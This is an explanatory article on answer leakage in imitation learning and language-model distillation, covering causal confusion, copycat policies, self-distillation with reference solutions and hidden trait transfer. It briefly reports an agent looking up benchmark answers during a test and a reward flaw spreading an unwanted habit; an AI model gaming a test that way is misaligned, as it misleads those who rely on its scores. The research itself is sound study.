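# Leaked answers in training data for imitation learning and distillation

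## What a leaked answer is and how it reaches the student

In imitation learning, a model called the student learns from examples of decisions made by a teacher, which may be a person, a program or another model. The student can agree with the teacher on nearly every training example and still lack the skill behind the decisions, because the examples may contain traces of each decision that are easier to learn than the reasons for it. Such a trace is called a leak. It is information about the teacher's decision that is available during training but, when the student is in use, is either missing or comes from the student itself.

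*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two driving models of identical design, both trained on recordings of a human driver. Model A receives a camera image that shows the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the recordings closely, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule is right in almost every frame of the recordings. When model A drives alone, however, the light comes on only if the model brakes, so the model never starts braking.

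The extra information made the student worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom of a fault they call causal misidentification. Later authors mostly call it causal confusion, after the paper's title, meaning that a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. The car is a thought experiment, but the paper also tests the effect in simulated tasks where the expert's previous action is added to the observation.

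### Fitting the recordings and driving the car

Both models in the example come from behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A developer records pairs of what the expert observed and what the expert did, then fits a policy to them, which is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The fitting does not distinguish what caused the expert's action from what was merely correlated with it.

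Developers check the fit by setting some of the recordings aside and counting the policy's mistakes on them, which gives the held-out error. This test is reasonable for an ordinary image classifier but nearly useless for model A, because the same expert drove the held-out recordings and the light comes on with the brake in those too. The flaw appears in closed-loop evaluation, where the policy itself acts and its actions affect what it observes next.

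The inputs a student sees in the recordings differ from those it meets on the road, a difference called distribution shift. Some shift occurs in imitation learning even without a leak. A student makes a small error, lands in a situation the expert never got into, has no example to follow, and errs again. A leak adds a more specific failure, because the input the student depends on most changes meaning. The brake light, which showed the expert's decision in training, shows the student's own decision on the road.

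### One hundred steps at a traffic light

Camera frames can leak the answer even without a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. The policy's input is a few recent camera frames instead of one, since a single frame gives no speeds. But two successive frames are also enough to recover what the driver was doing a moment ago.

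For example, suppose an expert driver brakes for 60 steps and then accelerates for 40. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action has 99 actions to predict, because the first step has no predecessor. It is wrong only on step 61, where the expert moves from brake to throttle, so it gets 98 of 99 right, or 99.0%. A second policy reads the traffic light, as the developer intended, but misjudges the image on 3% of steps, so it scores 97%.

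Training therefore selects the copier. The policy that reads the light would be selected only if its error fell below about 1%. Behavioural cloning often maximises the probability that a policy assigns to the expert's actions instead of counting hits, but copying still does better. If each policy's confidence matches its hit rate, the average loss per step (in natural logarithms) is about 0.06 for copying and 0.13 for reading the light. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem. Another recording of the same length still has one switch, whether the light changes after 30 steps or after 80, so the copier again scores 98 out of 99.

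When the copier drives, the car starts at rest with the brake on, so the copier keeps braking and never moves, even after the light turns green at step 61. That step was the only one it got wrong in the recording, and the only one that required a decision. The policy with the 3% error will press the throttle on about two of the 60 red steps, which is a real defect, and brake needlessly on about one of the 40 green steps, but it gets across the junction.

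Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem. They proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are also easy to recover from the observation history. In their experiments, some of the policies trained to control the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, never began to move from rest.

### Distillation, token by token

In the car examples, the trace is in the student's input. With language models, answers can also leak in other ways, because the teacher is often a model too, and the information it had when producing the training data can differ from what the student will have.

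Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in the Qwen3 models that appear in many of these studies.

In the simpler method, the teacher writes complete responses and the student learns to predict each next token. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, and it works even when the developer can access only the teacher's written outputs. In the other method, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole probability distribution over tokens at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that this conveys more, because the distribution also includes the relative probabilities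 the teacher assigned to the tokens it did not choose.

To compare two distributions, developers commonly use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For distributions p and q over tokens v it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

and it equals zero when p and q are the same. Suppose that the teacher gives the token "7" a probability of 0.9 and the token "8" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. With the teacher as p, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. With the student as p it is about 0.51, so direction matters. The teacher-first version, called forward KL, puts weight on every alternative that the teacher supports. The student-first version, reverse KL, penalises probability that the student spends on tokens the teacher considers unlikely.

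Distribution shift also occurs when a student trains on a teacher's finished solutions. The student has seen only the teacher's partial solutions, so after its first mistake it must continue from a partial solution unlike those it trained on. On-policy training addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's finished text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose fine moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches, and compares the on-policy method to having someone grade each of your own moves.

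This settles where the supervision falls. It leaves open what the teacher knew when it gave the supervision.

### A teacher that saw the answer

Privileged information is whatever the teacher has that the student will not have when it is used. The typical example is a worked solution to the training problem, which can reach the student through written text or token scores.

A leaked answer can reach the student through written text. A common way to teach a model to reason is to sample chains of reasoning, keep those that end in the correct answer, and train on them. When a model fails to solve a problem, some developers show it the answer and ask it to write a chain that arrives there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these answer-conditioned chains with answer-blind ones, written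 without seeing the answer, while keeping the generating model, the problems and the correctness filter the same. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The filter could not catch the problem because every chain in both sets was correct. Chains written with the answer in view tended to state it early and argue towards it, which a student can't do on a new problem because it doesn't have the answer. Most of the loss came from asking the model to reach the shown answer, and comparatively little from including the answer in the prompt.

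With token scores, the teacher does not have to write anything. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student's own model that also receives the reference solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe this teacher as better informed than the student but no stronger. In their toy example, the problem is 3 × 4 and the teacher is also given the answer, 12. The teacher's probabilities may lean towards "12" before the student has done any working, and training moves the student's probabilities the same way, although nothing in the student's prompt justifies the change.

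*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually literal sign of this. After such training, the model referred in its reasoning to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt, and it did so more often as training went on. The paper contrasts this with ordinary on-policy distillation, in which teacher and student read the same input. There, a stronger teacher's advantage lies in how it handles the input, which a student with enough capacity can partly learn, but no amount of capacity can give a student information that only the teacher was shown.

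### Habits that ride along with the teacher's outputs

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that are unrelated to the task. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers and punctuation remained, then trained a second model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference transferred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

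Hidden transfer through unrelated data looks real but fragile for now, and researchers dispute how far it extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two openly available models. They found that the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also generally faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, but the proof does not establish how large the effect is. They got their clearest results on OpenAI models, where the LoRA objection cannot be checked because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service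 works.

The evidence for transfer of visible style is stronger. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's text. Shared word sequences were unreliable evidence, but the students' preferred grammatical patterns (sequences of parts of speech) resembled those of their teachers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in a deployed system, where frequent goblin metaphors began with a misjudged reward for one playful personality setting. The habit then spread beyond that setting, and OpenAI found many goblins in the model-generated text on which it later fine-tuned GPT-5.5.

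A teacher's general disposition may also affect the student. *Imprinting* (October 2026) reports that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. The study starts with 16,364 science and mathematics questions and keeps only those that every version of the teacher answered correctly at least once. Students then learn from a base teacher, a harm-accepting one or a harm-avoiding one, on identical questions, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data. Neither the subject matter nor wrong answers can therefore explain a difference between these students.

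This kind of habit is not strictly a leaked answer. A liking for owls carries no information about a problem's solution, and the student does not come to depend on something that will later be missing. The habit matters here because it passes the same correctness filters as a leaked answer, and because anyone who finds an odd phrase in a student's output has to work out whether it comes from an answer the teacher saw or only from the teacher's habits.

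### Benchmark contamination and ordinary teacher error

Leakage was a term in statistics and data mining well before language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, later counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields and sorted the errors into types, two of which matter here. In the first, test data get mixed into the training data. In the second, the model uses a feature it should not have. Their example is a model that predicted high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. That feature leaks the answer because the prescription follows from the diagnosis the model is meant to make.

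Benchmark contamination belongs in the same category as the mixed-up test data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes it as benchmark items, or paraphrases, translations and discussions of them, appearing in a model's training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) define it more broadly as answer information that reaches the system by a route other than the capability claimed, and they include an agent that looks up the answer during the test. Under either definition, the score overstates what the model can do, and a clean test would correct the score without changing the model.

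A leak in the training examples damages the student, and it can do so even when the test set is uncontaminated. Lee and colleagues trained students on problems that did not appear in any of their evaluation sets, and the students' scores still fell. Test contamination makes a model look better on the benchmark than it will be in use, while a student trained on answer-conditioned chains does visibly worse on a fair test. The traffic-light copier does look good on held-out recordings, but only because those recordings include the expert's previous action, as the training data did.

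Ordinary teacher error is simpler than a leak. The teacher gets something wrong and the student learns the mistake. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's faulty partial solution. Using a better teacher, checking the answers and discarding the wrong ones are sensible remedies for such errors, but they don't fix a leak, because the teacher's outputs can already be correct. The driver in the recordings braked at the right moments, the answer-conditioned chains ended in the right answers, and showing a teacher the solution makes its outputs correct more often.

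## Why minimising imitation error rewards copying

In the traffic light example, behavioural cloning selects the copier because copying has the lower error on the recordings. Researchers have analysed this problem both when the student's input includes a trace of the expert's decision and when only the teacher has the information.

### Seeing a brake lamp lit and switching it on

De Haan and colleagues describe imitation with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. The state at any moment consists of several variables, such as the colour of the traffic light and the brake lamp on the dashboard. Variables with arrows to the expert's action are its causes, and the others, including the brake lamp, are nuisance variables. The previous state and the previous action have arrows to every variable in the current state, so the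 lamp can predict the current action without influencing it. The lamp is lit because the driver was braking a moment ago, and the red light that made the driver brake is usually still red, so the driver usually keeps braking.

The recording of the driver who brakes for 60 steps and then accelerates for 40 gives the size of the effect. Suppose the lamp shows what the foot was doing one step earlier. From the second step onwards the lamp is lit on 60 steps, and the driver brakes on 59 of them. It is dark on the other 39, and the driver brakes on none of those. So

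p(brake | lamp lit) = 59/60 ≈ 0.98 and p(brake | lamp dark) = 0.

Now suppose a mechanic disconnects the lamp from the pedal and switches it on and off at random. The driver is watching the traffic light and brakes on the same 59 steps out of 99, whatever the lamp shows:

p(brake | do(lamp lit)) = p(brake | do(lamp dark)) = 59/99 ≈ 0.60.

The notation do(…) means that someone has set a variable rather than observed it. On the graph, setting a variable deletes the arrows that lead into it. A policy that sees only the lamp learns the first pair of numbers from the recordings, but the second pair applies once the student's own foot controls the lamp.

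De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy can withstand any shift in the distribution of states only if it relies on the true causes of the expert's actions. To prove this, they consider a learner that agrees with the expert on p(action | do(state)) for every state and action. Once the arrows into the state are removed from the causal graph, a state variable is statistically independent of the action exactly when it has no arrow to the action. This assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the probabilities also appears in the graph. Since the learner and the expert have the same probabilities, they have the same independences and therefore the same arrows.

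The conclusion is about robustness to every conceivable intervention, which is more than driving requires. A deployed student encounters only states that its own actions and the road produce, so a policy that uses a nuisance variable can still do well if the variable stays correlated with the correct action. The brake lamp is dangerous because this correlation depends on who is driving.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the causes from recordings. Standard causal discovery algorithms look for variables that still carry information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tested this approach on MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, with the previous action added to the state. They measured mutual information, which is how much information one variable gives about another, in bits. The two real causes shared 0.38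 and 0.71 bits with the expert's action, and the added nuisance variable shared 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, with the nuisance variable slightly higher than the causes. The past almost fully determines the present in this simulator, so the algorithm has almost no information left to use. Finding the causes requires intervention, either by asking the expert about new states or by letting candidate policies act.

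### The covariate-shift objection

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) accepts that these policies fail but rejects the causal diagnosis. It attributes the problem to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right output for each input stays the same. The paper argues that this shift arises from feedback, because the student's actions affect its later inputs.

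Their formal argument is that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is not hidden, because the recordings contain it. When the input state includes everything the driver responds to, p(action | state) equals p(action | do(state)). Behavioural cloning then finds the right policy, given unlimited data covering every state and a model class that can express that policy.

In the traffic-light recording, seeing the lamp's state and setting it give different values, 0.98 and 0.60, when only the lamp is given. When the traffic light is also given, the two values agree, because the driver accelerates at a green light whether or not the lamp is lit. However, the recording has only one step, the 61st, with a green light and a lit lamp, so a student that gets this combination wrong loses only 1% of its score.

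When the copier drives, it spends 40 of its 100 steps in that combination, where the expert spent one. Spencer and colleagues bound the number of mistakes in such cases. Let ε be the student's error rate on the expert's states, and suppose no state is more than C times as common for the student as for the expert. Over T steps, the student then makes at most T · C · ε mistakes on average. For the copier, this bound is 100 × 40 × 0.01 = 40, and it does make 40 mistakes because it brakes on every green step.

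The paper sorts imitation problems into three regimes according to ε and C. In the easy regime, the student's model class includes the expert's policy, so enough data will bring ε to zero, and the product of ε and C will also be zero.

In the "Goldilocks" regime, the student cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state with at least some small probability, which keeps C finite. A developer with a simulator can then let the student drive, estimate how often it reaches each state, and reweight the expert's recorded steps to match those frequencies. Step 61 would count forty times, raising the copier's error from 1% to 40%, and the policy that misreads the light 3% of the time would have the lower error.

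In the hard regime, the student cannot match the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visited. C is then infinite, and reweighting cannot help because the expert's data contains no examples from those states. Mistakes can grow with the square of T. The known solution is to keep asking the expert what to do in the states the student reaches. The DAgger algorithm does this and reduces the growth to linear.

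Spencer and colleagues concede to de Haan and colleagues that a student will do badly, even with unlimited data, if the expert acted on something the data do not contain. Comparing students trained with and without the nuisance variable, as the recordings grow in number and variety, would therefore test the dispute. If the student with the variable catches up, the problem was a shortage of data or model capacity, and if it never does, the input is missing something the expert acted on.

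Their experiments support the first reading for standard benchmarks. With 25 expert runs per task, plain behavioural cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They also repeated experiments in which earlier authors, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and other model classes. They take this mainly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, since engineers building self-driving systems keep encountering the failure.

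Spencer and colleagues have the better case on the formal question, as long as the input is complete. The causal graph is still useful because it identifies the features that will change meaning, which are those that follow from the student's own actions, before the student takes control, whereas reweighting identifies them only afterwards.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

A sequence model can go wrong in a related way when it both predicts text or actions and produces them. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert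 opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

When the model then has to choose, it picks box 1 at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. In the notation above, p(prize | box 1) = 1 while p(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. The model treats its own random choice as if an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

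Suppose one of two boxes pays out on 80% of tries and the other on 30%, and the expert opens the better box 90% of the time. The model opens box 1 by chance and gets nothing. Getting nothing has probability 0.2 if box 1 is the better one and 0.7 if it is the worse one, so the probability that box 1 is better should fall from 50% to 22%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies 0.2 by the expert's 0.9 and 0.7 by the expert's 0.1, and the probability rises to 72% instead. The model will then probably open box 1 again and count that choice as further evidence.

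The copier at the traffic light also keeps braking because it has been braking, but a more varied set of recordings would have exposed that error. Here the records lack a variable that the expert used, so more records of the same kind would not correct the model. If the model's input included the prize's location, the problem would disappear, because observing an action and setting it by intervention would then give the same prediction. Otherwise, the remedy is to treat only observations as evidence and to enter the model's own past actions as do(…). That requires knowing which parts of the sequence the model produced and what causes what.

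Answer-conditioned chains of reasoning have the structure of the box example. They tend to state the answer early, and that answer is correct because the writer had already seen it. A student trained on many of these chains learns to treat an early answer as reliable. In use, it writes a guess, the guess becomes part of its input, and it continues the chain as though the guess were known to be correct. Ortega and colleagues did not test this case, but their analysis predicts it.

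### When only the teacher has the information

Extra information can be used in training without causing harm. Robert and Qader trace the idea to Vapnik and Vashist, who in 2009 proposed a theory of learning with privileged information. In their scheme, the extra information helps the learner identify difficult training examples but is not used in the final decision. Lopez-Paz and colleagues later showed that distillation is a special case of this framework.

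*Learning by Cheating* trains a self-driving car in two stages. The first driving agent is given the exact layout of the scene. A second agent, which has only a camera, then learns to imitate the first. According to Robert and Qader, this succeeds because the camera image contains the information given to the first agent. They conclude that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from its own inputs.

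*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when the student cannot infer the information the teacher acts on. In one example, there are four doors. The first needs a code, which the student can work out by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student sees the teacher open doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often but cannot see why, so it learns to pick one of the three at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. Entering the code would have earned 1, but the student does not learn this by imitation because the teacher never opens the first door.

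The student does badly because it averages the teacher's decisions, even though each one was optimal. Weihs and colleagues prove that if a student can express any policy its observations allow, and it minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, then its policy for an observation is the average of the teacher's policies over all the states that produce that observation. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and this average the imitation gap. Following imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the door example, the student would first have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by luck, so Weihs and colleagues judge starting with imitation to be worse than using reinforcement learning alone.

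Their lighthouse example shows that averaging can also keep an imitator from learning to search for information. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and it can see only nearby squares. Suppose each end is 10 squares away and the agent sees one square ahead. The informed teacher needs 10 steps. A sensible uninformed agent walks to one end and turns round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator has learnt to move left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 in all to reach the goal.

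These figures assume that the training states come from random wandering. If they came from the teacher's walks, and the student could see the past moves, the first step would reveal where the goal was. The student would learn to continue in the direction of the first step. When acting on its own, it would then follow its random first step as if that step were evidence about the goal, as in the box example.

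Weihs and colleagues respond by limiting when the student imitates the teacher. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary policy to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where that policy confidently reproduces the teacher's action, and learns mainly from rewards elsewhere.

Letting the student see its history can reduce the gap, since the past may reveal part of what the teacher knew. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) targets the average of the expert's actions given the whole history, which is again an averaged teacher. The paper shows that behavioural cloning can miss even this target when the recordings contain noise that neither the expert nor the student saw.

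Shao and colleagues use airline pricing as an example. Staff set a profit margin using what they know about the season, which the data omit. The final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which are missing from the data and unknown to the staff. Past prices are informative about both the season and the costs, so a student that imitates final prices from the history also learns to reproduce the noise from costs. Shao and colleagues remove this bias by using older history, assuming that noise from long enough ago is unrelated to today's. They treat causal confusion as a special case of their framework by representing the misleading correlation as a hidden confounder, although de Haan and colleagues' setting implicitly has no hidden variables.

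A student may be unable to learn from data that lack some information, even if it can see that information when deployed. Suppose some records show that a person carried an umbrella on 60% of days but omit the weather. If 60% of those days were wet, the records fit someone who carries an umbrella only in the rain, but if 60% were dry, they fit someone who carries one only when it is dry. A student that can see today's weather but doesn't know how many of the recorded days were wet can't tell which rule the person followed, and if it picks the wrong one, it will be wrong every day.

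Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They consider missing context that does not affect how the environment changes, but whose distribution may differ between the training data and deployment. The data then cannot distinguish between some expert policies, and a policy that is ideal under one reward can be the worst possible under another. Imitation can still succeed if the reward does not depend on the context.

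### The loss that no student can remove

On-policy self-distillation has the same structure as the door example, with the reference solution in place of the winning door. Yang and colleagues prove an identity that gives the size of the resulting gap.

Fix a problem and the text written so far. Let r be the privileged information, Tᵣ(v) the probability that the teacher gives token v after seeing r, and S(v) the student's probability. Write T̄(v) for the average of Tᵣ(v) over the possible values of r. The self-distillation loss is the divergence from teacher to student, averaged over r:

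L = Eᵣ Σ Tᵣ(v) · log( Tᵣ(v) / S(v) ).

Multiplying and dividing by T̄(v) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

L = Eᵣ Σ Tᵣ(v) · log( Tᵣ(v) / T̄(v) ) + Eᵣ Σ Tᵣ(v) · log( T̄(v) / S(v) ).

In the second term the logarithm does not depend on r, so taking the average replaces Tᵣ with T̄, and the term becomes KL(T̄ ‖ S). The first term is the average divergence of the informed teacher from the averaged one. By definition, that is the mutual information between the token and r. Hence

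L = KL(T̄ ‖ S) + I(token; r).

Only the first term depends on the student S, and it is zero when S = T̄. The student's best policy is therefore the averaged teacher T̄, as in Weihs and colleagues' result, and the remaining loss is the mutual information.

Suppose a problem has two equally likely solutions, A and B, and the next token depends on which one the writer is following. The teacher puts 0.9 on the token that fits the solution it sees and 0.1 on the other. The average is 0.5 for each token, so 0.5 is the best the student can do. The remaining loss is

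0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A student that always gives solution A probability 0.9 and solution B probability 0.1 has zero loss when the teacher saw A and a loss of 2.54 bits when the teacher saw B. Its average loss is 1.27 bits, more than twice that of a student that gives each solution probability 0.5.

By the argument so far, a student that fully minimises the loss over references it truly cannot predict ends up uncertain where it should be. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the objective ill-posed and trace leakage to it. That claim requires a further argument about how training proceeds.

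### From leftover loss to leakage

Training adjusts the student in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The simplest case is the raw score that the network gives a token before the scores become probabilities. Robert and Qader give the gradient for that score as S(v) − Tᵣ(v), which again splits in two:

S(v) − Tᵣ(v) = [ S(v) − T̄(v) ] + [ T̄(v) − Tᵣ(v) ].

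The first bracket moves the student towards the averaged teacher. The second is the deviation caused by the particular reference that the teacher saw. In the example, the first bracket is zero once the student reaches 0.5. For the token that fits A, the second bracket is −0.4 when the teacher saw A, which raises the token's score, and +0.4 when the teacher saw B, which lowers it. These two changes cancel on average.

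Yang and colleagues divide training into two phases on this basis. Early on, the student is far from the averaged teacher, so the first part dominates and the student improves. Later, the first part shrinks but the deviation does not, so the updates increasingly follow individual references. They argue that the student then starts to store links between problems and their references in its weights. They connect this to their finding that leakage kept rising while accuracy peaked early. *DemoPSD* (2026), a later paper on self-distillation, repeats this account and describes the ill-posedness as proved.

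The proof establishes only two results. First, the student cannot match every informed version of the teacher, and the proof quantifies the shortfall. Second, the expected gradient is the same as the gradient towards the averaged teacher. If that teacher is a good model to follow, any harm must come from the limited number of samples, memorisation, or the path that training takes.

Sampling noise alone is a weak explanation, because nearly all machine learning has it. When a model learns to predict coin tosses, every toss pushes its estimate up or down and its loss never falls below one bit, but with small steps the estimate settles near one half. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that zero-mean pushes need not cancel in a nonlinear system. They also argue that when the teacher shares the student's changing weights, each drift makes the teacher more sensitive to the reference, which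 enlarges the next drift. Their argument for this loop is verbal and does not prove that the drift will lead towards leakage rather than somewhere harmless.

The formula meant to tie the deviation to the mutual information also contains a mistake. It sums each token's variance but omits the cross terms between tokens. The paper's appendix acknowledges the omission and calls the result a lower bound, but the cross terms can be negative. For example, if the student's parameters can only raise or lower the scores of "so" and "thus" together, and the teacher's preference between them depends on the reference, the mutual information and the formula's variance are both positive. The actual deviation is zero, however, because the two tokens' effects on the parameters cancel. The practical effect of the mistake may be small, since a large network can adjust the scores of almost any two tokens separately.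 Still, it does not follow that more mutual information always means a larger deviation.

Memorisation is a more serious possibility, and it means the 0.53 bits are irreducible only if the reference is uncertain given the problem. A typical training set has one reference per problem, but Yang and colleagues say the reference should still count as uncertain because the student can neither see it nor derive it. That is reasonable for a new problem. On the training set, though, a student with enough capacity can learn that this problem goes with solution A, answer with probability 0.9, and bring its loss to zero. If it is equally confident on new problems but right only half the time, its average loss on them is 1.27 bits.

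However, memorising individual references probably cannot explain Yang and colleagues' curves. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps, and they tracked leakage for 100 steps. At the batch size of 256 they give for their main experiments, 100 steps cover 25,600 of the roughly 123,000 problems in the set, so most problems would have come up at most once.

A simpler explanation is that the averaged teacher is itself a poor model to follow. Averaging removes behaviour that depends on a particular reference, but keeps behaviour that comes from having any reference. A teacher that can see a solution may mention "the reference solution" whichever solution it sees, so the phrase survives the average, and the supposedly harmless part of the gradient teaches it to the student. The student can learn to state answers early or skip a check in the same way. In the door example, the averaged teacher earned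 −0.67 even without sampling noise or memorisation, because an informed teacher never demonstrates what to do when one doesn't know. *DemoPSD* similarly says that a student that copied the teacher exactly would lose its own capacity for reasoning, even without leakage.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reference from the effect of distillation in a controlled study, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They gave a frozen teacher different amounts of information about the same problems, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a full reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). The teacher always used thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering, while the student wrote short direct answers during training. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 2.4 points with either kind of reference and 1.8 points with none. The 0.6-point difference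 could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore came from a thinking teacher correcting a non-thinking student, and the amount of privileged information made little difference.

When Zhang and colleagues let the student think at length during training too, the same references made it worse instead of better. This fits the theory in one respect. If teacher and student share the same weights, thinking mode and sampling settings, they differ at first only in what the reference adds, so without it the student would initially have nothing to learn. With the difference in mode gone, most of what the student learns at first comes from information it cannot have. The longer responses also changed how much of each answer the teacher scored, so the reference may not be the only cause of the losses. But the teacher's weights stayed frozen, so a student can get worse even without the drifting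 teacher in Yang and colleagues' feedback loop.

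## Experiments that add the expert's action to the observation

In ordinary recordings, a trace of the expert's action is mixed with everything else the student sees, so it is hard to tell why a student fails. De Haan and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the trace themselves.

### Two students and one extra input

Each experiment compared two students trained on the same demonstrations with the same network design. One student also received the expert's previous action as an input. In MountainCar, this added a third number to the car's position and velocity. In Hopper, it added three numbers to the 11 that describe the robot's body. In three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), the student saw two successive screen frames, with the previous action shown as a small white digit in the corner. The other student received random noise in place of the action in MountainCar and Hopper,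 and the unaltered screen in the Atari games. The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

Without the leak, the students approached the expert's reward as the number of recorded steps grew from 100 to 5,000 in MountainCar and from 100 to 300,000 in Hopper. With the leak, they improved much more slowly. In a 2018 workshop version, de Haan and colleagues also tried Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where the student with the leak did not improve at all between 100 and 300,000 steps. Spencer and colleagues' argument can be tested by checking whether more data lets the student with the leak catch up. The results in MountainCar and Hopper are consistent with a shortage of data. The Walker2d result fits this explanation less well, but the student without the leak did well there, so the input contained what the expert used. Even 300,000 steps probably included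 too few in which the expert changed what it was doing.

In Pong, the student with the leak had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but also a lower reward in play. In a preprint of the paper, de Haan and colleagues report a Pong score of 15.0 without the digit and −4.0 with it, on a scale from −21 to 21. Adding the digit also lowered the reward in UpNDown from 80.9 to 24.8 and in Enduro from 39.5 to 30.5. The lower loss in Pong answers the possible objection that the digit merely distracted the student, which could be raised because the control screen in the Atari comparison had no digit. A meaningless digit would not have helped the student predict the expert.

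### One policy for every choice of inputs

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a student for every possible choice of inputs and then finding out which choice works when the student acts.

The method needs an input made of separate variables, which MountainCar and Hopper already provide. For the Atari games, the researchers trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and is trained to keep them independent of one another. The list had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

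A mask G is a list of ones and zeros, one for each variable, and a zero hides that variable from the student. Instead of training a separate network for each mask, de Haan and colleagues trained one network f on all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X is the input and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one that happens to be zero. Each training example comes with a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains visible. MountainCar has 8 possible masks, Hopper has 16,384, and a list of 30 numbers has more than a billion.

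The demonstrations cannot show which mask is right, so the student has to act in the environment. In the version that uses returns, the student plays an episode with one mask, records the total reward, and repeats this with other masks. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the reward.

For example, suppose four MountainCar episodes all keep the position. The return is −120 with only velocity added, −160 with velocity and the previous action, −180 with neither, and −190 with only the previous action. Episodes with velocity average −140 and those without it average −185, so velocity gets a weight of +45. Episodes with the previous action average −175 and those without it −150, so the previous action gets a weight of −25. The next masks will include velocity more often and the previous action less often, and the final mask keeps the variables with positive weights.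 This avoids testing every mask, but it can miss a variable that helps only in combination with another.

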